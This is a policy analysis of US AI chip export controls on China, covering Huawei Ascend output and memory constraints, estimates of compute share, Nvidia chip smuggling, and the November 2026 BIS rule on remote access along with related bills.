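SMIC can make more Ascend dies than Huawei needs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Ascend would need at most 20,000 of them. If so, equipment controls limit the quality of Huawei's processors much more than their number, and the Institute for Progress gives those controls too much credit for the shortage.

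Production is slow, however. JP Morgan estimated that turning a fresh wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, compared with about three on similar processes at TSMC, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. At that rate, wafers SMIC started in response to a surge of orders in May 2026 would become finished chips around January 2027.

The tightest limit is the supply of HBM, which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies and wiring them together. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei has to share that supply with Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other designers. Even if Huawei got three quarters of CXMT's HBM output in 2026, as Epoch AI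 assumes, and all of a smaller company's, it would have enough for only about 240,000 chips.

Huawei has stretched its supply by designing the 950PR without standard HBM. The chip probably uses something closer to the cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT makes in volume. That would explain why a 950PR reads its memory at only half the speed of a 910C.

Huawei has also relied on parts from abroad. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for a Chinese company that was secretly buying for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blamed TSMC's poor checks and estimated that the dies had about as much computing power as 1 million H100s. Chinese companies also bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory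 from Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the foreign stockpile in 2026. Its estimate for the year divides Huawei's output by source of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Memory other than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

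About a third of these 1.5 million chips need foreign memory. That third provides about 44% of the computing power, if a 910C counts as 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as half of one. Much of Huawei's growth therefore came from gaps in the controls. Supporters of the controls can fairly say that those gaps were failures of enforcement, and expect growth to slow as the stock of foreign memory runs out. Critics can reply that enforcement is part of the policy, so its failures count against the controls.

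Epoch AI calculates that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, little more than its total for 2026. This estimate excludes chips without HBM, which Huawei could keep making. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's October forecast that China will make 68% of its own AI chips in 2027.

### How well the production estimates have held up

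Supporters' early estimates of Huawei's output were too low. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's median case was that Huawei would make 400,000. He also used a deliberately aggressive assumption of 800,000, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now puts the actual figure at 800,000, and Tom's Hardware published a shipment table that lists 812,000.

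McGuire's two cases for 2026 were 1 million and 2 million chips. Epoch AI's median is 1.5 million, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of the year, so Huawei would need about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million.

The mix of chips in Epoch AI's estimate is harder to believe. After the estimate was made, Xu said in September that few 950PRs had reached the market, which is hard to reconcile with 750,000 in the year. If most of IDC's 572,000 chips were 910Cs, Huawei had shipped more of them by June than Epoch AI thought Huawei's foreign memory could support all year. The stockpile may have been larger, or IDC may have counted smaller Ascend models and chips left over from 2025, so it is uncertain when Huawei will run out of foreign memory.

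McGuire's broader conclusion still holds despite these errors because he also tested it against the higher numbers. In his aggressive case, Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei met the aggressive assumption for 2025 but was still far behind Nvidia.

### Comparing total computing power

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia is different from comparing China with the United States, because Nvidia sells worldwide, China has other chipmakers, and American companies such as Google also design chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a broader count, published on 27 October 2026, which estimates how much AI computing power has ended up in each country since 2022. The estimate puts the American share at 72% and the Chinese share, including chips made in China, at about 10%.

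| Source and date | What it compares | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025 | Output of Huawei and Nvidia in 2026 | Chip ratings × assumed production | Huawei at under 3% in the median case, 4% in the aggressive one |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Output of Huawei and Nvidia in 2026 | Chip ratings × production estimated from memory supply | Huawei under 4%, with an upper bound of 6% |
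| Epoch AI, 27 October 2026 | Computing power acquired since 2022 | Customs records and Chinese production | US ahead by about 7 to 1 |
| Parrack, 29 October 2026 | US and Chinese computing power | Existing estimates | US ahead by about 9 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group, 2 December 2026 | Computing power installed in the US and available to Chinese firms | Scenarios to 2030 | US ahead by about 6 to 1 in 2027, before stricter enforcement |

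Epoch AI can use customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. According to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, the United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Within China, there is a similar gap between IDC's unit shares and shares of computing power.

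Rhodium Group's ratio is lower partly because Rhodium counts everything available to Chinese companies, including Nvidia chips that they rent abroad. A count of each country's imports would assign those chips to the country where they are installed.

Supporters have long put the American share of AI computing capacity at about 75%. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* (September 2025) stated that the United States was home to "nearly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing resources". The figure probably came from an Epoch AI dataset of known AI supercomputers, which covered only a minority of the world's capacity. Epoch AI later estimated that the United States held about 75% of frontier capacity at the end of 2025, 蕃新聞 reported. The import data, which come from a different method, give similar shares, so the figure is a reasonable approximation.

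It is harder to say how much of the American lead comes from the controls. According to McGuire, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors in late 2025. He also cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that the ratio would reach nine to one by 2027. He thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't buy the chips. But the American spending boom followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first chip controls, and American companies would have pulled ahead to some extent even without the controls.

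Beijing also contributed to the shortage in 2026. McGuire warned that if Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China that year, the country would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress forecast that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the American advantage over China in newly produced computing power from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. The ranges reflect different assumptions about precision and Chinese demand.

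Neither forecast came true, because China admitted only small numbers of H200s. McGuire had called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to better chips. But China also restricted imports of the better H200 after the US approved its export. Chinese officials were willing to give up computing power to protect their own industry, so supporters of the controls can't attribute the whole shortage to American policy.

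In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the American lead depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows. If Washington strictly enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, the lead doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, but falls to 5 times if production grows quickly. Under a looser policy that lets Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies, the 2030 lead is 3 times with fast growth and 5 times with slow growth, the same as under strict controls with fast growth.

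### Large clusters and their cost in power

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, but the connections work less well in very large systems. In its 384-chip CloudMatrix system, as in Nvidia's current 72-chip equivalent, all the chips can communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build such a network for the 8,192 chips of the Atlas 950, so it arranges them in layers: 64 to a rack, 16 racks to a group of 1,024, and 8 groups to the full system. Data going to a distant chip passes through several shared connections, any of which may be congested. Huawei advertises a speed of 1 terabyte per second for each chip, but this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly.

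Software can reduce the problem by assigning work so that chips that communicate heavily are close together. Some large models suit this arrangement because they divide their parameters into many "experts" and use only a few for each piece of text, so a system can spread the experts over thousands of chips and send short messages between them. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge how well this works across a full Atlas 950.

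Clusters of weaker chips also need more electricity. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and its newer generations do more work per watt. Epoch AI does not expect Horinger to become more efficient. It projects 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 megawatts in early 2028, or 2.5 kilowatts each.

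China can probably afford the electricity. McGuire himself lists power generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States, and some local governments subsidise data centers that use domestic chips. The number of chips is a more serious constraint. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026, enough for only 39 Atlas 950 systems. Xu says a cluster of 256,000 Ascend chips is being installed. It would take about a sixth of Huawei's estimated output for the year and, if it uses the 950 series, would have the computing power of about 130,000 H100s.

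Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so the new Huawei cluster would have about 11%. Huawei can give one customer a very large machine by connecting its chips well, but doing so doesn't increase the computing power available to the country as a whole.

### Running models and training them

Chinese companies can run a model on chips that would be poor for training it, because each request needs far fewer chips than a training run and requests can go to separate machines. This weakens the case for the controls if China's main need is to offer AI services to its businesses and consumers. Running models on such chips also suits China's priorities as the researcher Kyle Chan described them to the House China committee in April 2026. He said that Chinese policymakers and companies as a whole were running several AI races, including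 efforts to make models more efficient.

But writing out an answer depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and fast memory is what Huawei lacks most. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's 2026 output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia led by nearly 200 times in computing power and 71 times in memory bandwidth, falling to about 100 and 32 times by 2028. As the objection predicts, Huawei trails by less in bandwidth, which matters most for running models, but it is still far behind.

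The amount of computing power needed to run models has also grown. An AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more than a chatbot that answers one question, and a company may run thousands of agents at once. Parrack argues that the American lead matters most for running models. If American and Chinese models were equally good, a country with nine times the computing power could run about nine times as many copies, in business or in the armed forces.

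### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would suggest. On 12 November 2026 Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated that American laboratories led by six to nine months and that the United States had roughly seven times China's computing power. If the controls were meant to preserve "as large of a lead as possible", as Jake Sullivan said, a lead of six to nine months is a modest result after four years of restrictions.

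Supporters answer that following costs less than leading, because a developer can learn from published research and train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on computing power in the previous year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Those companies could not have paid for all the experiments that American laboratories ran, but they could use what those laboratories learned.

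More computing power also has diminishing returns in research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times faster. On those figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so doubling the speed would take about four times as many chips. A large gap in chips can therefore exist alongside a fairly small gap in models.

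A single good model does not need an enormous cluster either. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible. As far as raw computing power goes, it is. Suppose each chip had a 910C's rating and did useful work at a quarter of it. Together they would perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token of text. A model that uses 50 billion of its parameters at a time and learns from 30 trillion tokens would need

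6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which the cluster could complete in about ten days. Even at a tenth of that efficiency, it would take less than four months.

The practical difficulty is keeping tens of thousands of chips working together. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 but never completed a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, according to Epoch AI. Meituan's claim suggests that some Chinese companies have since managed large projects with domestic chips. But Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it, and few disclose exactly which chips they used to train their best models.

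This leaves two explanations for the small gap. Chinese laboratories may have become efficient enough to need much less computing power, in which case the chip controls do little to hold back their best models. Or they may have kept up largely by using Nvidia chips rented abroad or bought through smugglers, and the outputs of American models. DeepSeek's own statements give some support to the idea that chips matter. McGuire notes that the company repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model.

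Events since November 2026 may help separate the two. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that month that Washington and American AI companies were both cracking down on methods Chinese developers had long relied on. If American chips and model outputs kept those developers close to American companies, the gap should widen during 2027. If it stays at six to nine months, supporters will find it much harder to argue that a lead in computing power produces a lead in AI.

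## What Washington did after the reports

Washington began closing those routes on 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule took effect that restricts the American chips Chinese companies rent abroad. The officials who published the rule gave reasons other than Huawei's gains, and BIS had been dealing with the problem since at least May. The rule took effect five weeks after Reuters reported IDC's figures and two months after Eric Xu claimed the lead for Ascend.

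### Controls with gaps

Critics of the export controls say that cutting China off from Nvidia strengthened Huawei, while supporters say it left China short of computing power. Both sides assume that China was cut off. In November 2026, support grew for a third view: neither argument had been properly tested, because so many restricted chips had reached Chinese developers.

The critics' prediction applies to developers who have to use Ascend, but leading Chinese laboratories could still get Nvidia chips for training. The supporters' prediction applies to laboratories that run short of chips. If Chinese developers trained their models on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, the small gap between those models and American ones is weak evidence of what a real shortage would do.

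This view can excuse any result. A government that has failed to enforce a rule for four years may also fail in the fifth. Calling the controls "untested" also goes too far. By Epoch AI's count, China has only about 10% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022, so even controls with gaps probably kept some computing power out of China. How much the gaps weaken the evidence depends on how many chips came through them.

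### How many restricted chips reached China

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 4 December, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The figure measures the electricity the chips draw. An H100 server needs up to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply roughly 1.15 million H100s. A B200 server needs about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so the same power would supply about 830,000 B200s, which have the computing power of 1.9 million H100s. If the estimate includes cooling, the number of chips is somewhat lower.

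If SemiAnalysis is right, restricted Nvidia chips have given China more computing power, even at the lower figure, than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

Most of the data behind the estimate is private. The part SemiAnalysis has published comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country that made them. A Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's.

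The difference shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through third countries. It does not show that the trade is illegal, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no special licence. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this but point to prices. The average value per unit in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade rose steeply in 2026, to between $350,000 and $450,000. They write that only one type of chip costs that much. The unit is presumably a whole server, since one accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and a server with eight costs several hundred thousand. Few ordinary servers cost nearly that much, so AI servers probably make up most of the trade by value.

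SemiAnalysis estimates the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. If they were all B200s, those chips would draw about 0.4 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

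There are several reasons to treat even the $11 billion with caution:

- An average price can mislead. A customs officer may record a rack of 72 chips, worth millions of dollars, as one unit, which would raise the average for a large number of cheap servers.
- Some of the AI servers were legal. The 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers, worth about $1 billion at the same price.
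- Memory became much more expensive in 2026, which raised the price of ordinary servers too, though nowhere near tenfold.
- SemiAnalysis believes that chips re-exported from the United States are the largest source, and figures for trade through Southeast Asia can't confirm that.

The article calls smuggling "undeniable", which is fair if it means that smuggling happens on a large scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is consistent with that, putting smuggled chips at about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, but the amount is much less certain.

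Smuggling on this scale would also help explain IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia chips for the first half of 2026, which is far more than Nvidia's official sales could account for. If half of the 220,000 chips had arrived by June and IDC counted them, they would make up about 16% of that figure. If most of them were B200s, they could cancel Huawei's probable lead in computing power.

### Huang's resignation and testimony

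*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

The relationship matters for export policy because Nvidia sold chips to Megaspeed, and a seller is supposed to check where its chips are going. Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Information put the resulting sales to China at more than $7 billion. These press reports concern a matter still under investigation and do not establish that Huang knew of any diversion.

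Before the scandal, Huang had for years denied that smugglers were moving Nvidia's chips to China and said that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons. On 1 December, two House committees questioned him for nearly 12 hours, and he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). These answers don't confirm the allegations, but they are much less certain than his earlier statements.

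Two days later Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Elizabeth Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, was more careful and said the committee was beginning to gather facts. He told Huang he would demand that Nvidia keep all documents related to the case.

Scott's opening statement, in Hendrix's transcript, shows how the debate had shifted. Scott listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls, and said members of both parties had been raising them for several months. He asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He did not mention Huawei, and said the race with China "is not simply about market share".

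Huang's case for selling to China depends partly on Washington being able to set limits that American companies will keep to. The scandal weakened that assumption but provided no new evidence about Huawei. A senator who thought in October that H200 sales would slow Huawei's growth had no reason to change that view in December, but had good reason to ask who would end up with the chips.

### What the November rule covers

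Until November, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips remotely that it was not allowed to import. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

ByteDance, for example, used more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in a Norwegian data center run by the British company Nscale, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Nscale's contract was with Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The documents for Nscale's planned US share sale list Spring as a significant customer but don't mention ByteDance directly.

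The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not ban such rentals outright. It controls the chips according to who will use them. Its two main licence requirements work separately:

| | Data centers with Chinese customers | Five countries |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Advanced chips for a data center outside the United States that supplies Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold | Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
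| Reason BIS gives | Chinese companies could use the chips to train and run advanced models | A "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommendation systems | Companies with headquarters in the United States, on condition of monthly reports |

The first requirement applies wherever the data center is, if the customer is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Johnson describes the requirement as covering data centers in those countries, but the rule text bases it on the customer's home country. ByteDance would therefore not avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

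A seller needs the licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to such a data center, and BIS expects the seller to investigate who owns its customers. If a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever transfers the chips must apply for the licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so it can still approve a rental.

An American cloud company can ship chips to its own data center in Singapore without the licence required for the five countries. It would still need a licence if it knew the site would supply Chinese customers above the threshold.

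That threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS also used in its January rule on the H200. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes that data centers which share work as a single system count together. An H200 scores about 15,800 (989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits) and a B200 scores 36,000. The threshold is therefore

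12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s, or 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway come to six times the threshold.

A cluster of 333 B200s can serve many users but is poorly suited to training a leading model. Its rated speed is about 0.75 exaflops at 16 bits. Training a model with a trillion parameters might require 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the cluster about 18 months at a quarter of its rated speed. The threshold therefore allows small rentals but blocks those large enough for frontier training.

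Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to operators that want to keep buying American chips. Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so operators may dispute their liability for past business.

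The exemption for recommendation systems may be difficult to police. BIS reasons that software that picks videos or products for customers is less of a threat than an advanced AI model. But the same B200s can run both, and an operator may have trouble telling which one its customer is running. ByteDance, whose business is built on recommending videos, could legitimately claim the exemption for part of its rented capacity.

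The rule applies to exports and to transfers of chips abroad, so it does not cover chips installed in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that it is not illegal for Chinese companies to build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

A third part of the rule covers chip manufacturing. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and designers in countries that need a licence now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This part is the most directly relevant to Huawei's supply because Huawei got nearly 3 million Ascend dies from TSMC through another company. It tightens checks on foreign factories but does not cover Huawei's production in China.

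### What prompted the rule

BIS announced the rule in mid-November, days after Huang resigned. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain the timing, but officials are unlikely to have drafted 132 pages of regulation in under a week. Before the rule was published, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it was long-awaited and could help the department answer its critics.

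The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been working on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad well before the market reports. On 31 May, it told exporters in guidance that they still needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China (BIS, 2026). The guidance did not close the rental route, which also gives Chinese companies computing power in third countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The rule text adds that advanced models could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Neither the press release nor the rule's summary mentions Huawei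 or Nvidia's share of the Chinese market.

In the same press release, BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The release's wording suggests that BIS wanted to show that the decision came from elsewhere in the administration, but doesn't make clear whether there was a disagreement or what it was about.

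BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Agencies often use this procedure in emergencies. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, and BIS can still change the details.

The public record links the rule to remote access and diversion, which already worried officials before Xu spoke. The October reports may still have come up in private discussions.

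### What Chinese laboratories stand to lose

How much the rule slows a Chinese laboratory depends on how much of its computing power it rents abroad. According to Parrack's figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so a laboratory would have to lose three quarters of its computing power to halve its research speed.

A laboratory that rents most of its chips could lose that much, while one that rents a tenth would slow down by only about 5%. The loss would be greater if the rented chips were much better for training than the ones it has in China. Release dates also depend on staff, data and competition, so these figures are only a rough guide.

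Even a laboratory that depends on rented chips may not lose all of them, because it could rent below the threshold and BIS could license some larger contracts. A Chinese company that already has Nvidia chips in China can keep using them even if it loses its rentals.

The rule could still affect laboratories before the 90 days are over, because suppliers tend to avoid risk. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

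Those reactions could hurt customers with no connection to China. A Malaysian or Indonesian company that wants Nvidia chips for its own use now needs a licence, and may have to wait even if BIS is likely to approve it. BIS says it will also consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives governments in the region a reason to police the trade themselves.

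If Chinese laboratories slow down in 2027, the rule may not be the only cause, because American AI companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs.

### Bills in Congress

In early December 2026, members of Congress were also working on a remote access bill, a bill on chipmaking equipment, and provisions in the annual defense bill. None had become law when Huang testified. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

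The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over the use of controlled technology through a network, so it could require a licence for remote access. BIS currently has to base its controls on the export or transfer of the chip, which is why a data center inside the United States can fall outside the November rule. A statute would also be harder for a later administration to undo, and would weaken any argument by data-center operators that BIS has no authority over renting out computing power.

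The House passed that bill in January 2026, eight months before Xu's claim. It is meant to close a gap in the law that exists regardless of Huawei's market share.

The MATCH Act would press allied governments to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that Chinese factories cannot easily replace, and American controls lose much of their effect if those companies can sell what American companies may not. Lawmakers introduced the bill in the spring of 2026, also before the market reports.

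Of the measures under discussion, the MATCH Act comes closest to addressing Huawei's position, because it would affect the factories that make Ascend processors and the memory they need. But the case for it depends on what those factories can produce, so it would be the same if Huawei had 10% of the market. Critics of the chip controls could also support the bill, since it would limit Huawei's supply without reducing Nvidia's sales.

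The defense bill offers a faster route. Congress passes one every year, so lawmakers often attach measures that might never get their own vote. Like the other two bills, it would normally need the signature of President Trump, who had approved H200 sales a year earlier.

No sponsor of these measures appears to have cited Xu's claim or IDC's count as the reason for acting. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott and Warren spoke about smuggling and national security. Warren said she had not met a single American who thought China's military should be able to use American AI technology. That argument doesn't depend on whether Nvidia or Huawei sells more chips in China.

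### China's response and demand for Ascend

Before November, Beijing had limited H200 imports and told state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips. These policies responded to earlier American restrictions and to China's own industrial goals, so they were not retaliation for the new rule. But they mean that Chinese officials will encourage a company that loses its rented Nvidia chips to choose Huawei or another domestic supplier.

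Liu Chang of the Chinese embassy had already objected to the "politicisation" of technology and trade in July, when discussing the H200. The same complaint applies to remote access, since the November rule restricts Chinese companies even when they rent chips in countries willing to host them.

Beijing's interests are divided, however. It held back H200 imports partly to protect Chinese chipmakers, but chips abroad gave Chinese AI laboratories more computing power without displacing chips that Huawei might have sold in China. Losing access to those chips abroad hurts the laboratories first, and helps Huawei only to the extent that it can supply replacements.

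As an illustration, if Chinese companies lost access to 100,000 B200s abroad, they would need to replace chips with a combined rating of 225 exaflops at 16 bits. That would take about 281,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, roughly half the number of chips that IDC says Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. With the 950DT, Huawei's new training chip, it would take about 450,000, more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects the company to make in the whole year.

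Huawei can't produce that many extra chips at short notice, so more demand would mean longer waits and higher prices. Some orders would go to Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and other Chinese suppliers. Laboratories would also have a stronger reason to make their existing Ascend chips work well.

Demand could also grow in the five countries that now need American licences, including Malaysia, where officials were reportedly considering the 910C. But Huawei still puts Chinese customers first, so for now it could probably supply only a few projects abroad.

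Critics of the controls would see this as confirmation that Washington is sending Huawei customers, money and engineers, and would expect Huawei to benefit more once Chinese factories can make more chips and memory. Supporters would point to how few Ascend chips had replaced the 100,000 missing B200s and conclude that the rule had worked.

Market figures would not settle the disagreement, because the two parts of the crackdown affect them differently. IDC counts shipments to data centers in China, so cutting off ByteDance's access to a B200 it rents in Norway cannot lower Nvidia's share. But the count may well include smuggled chips. If it does, and better enforcement had kept 110,000 of them out of China in the first half of 2026, Nvidia's total would have fallen from 678,000 to 568,000, and Huawei would have led the market with 572,000.
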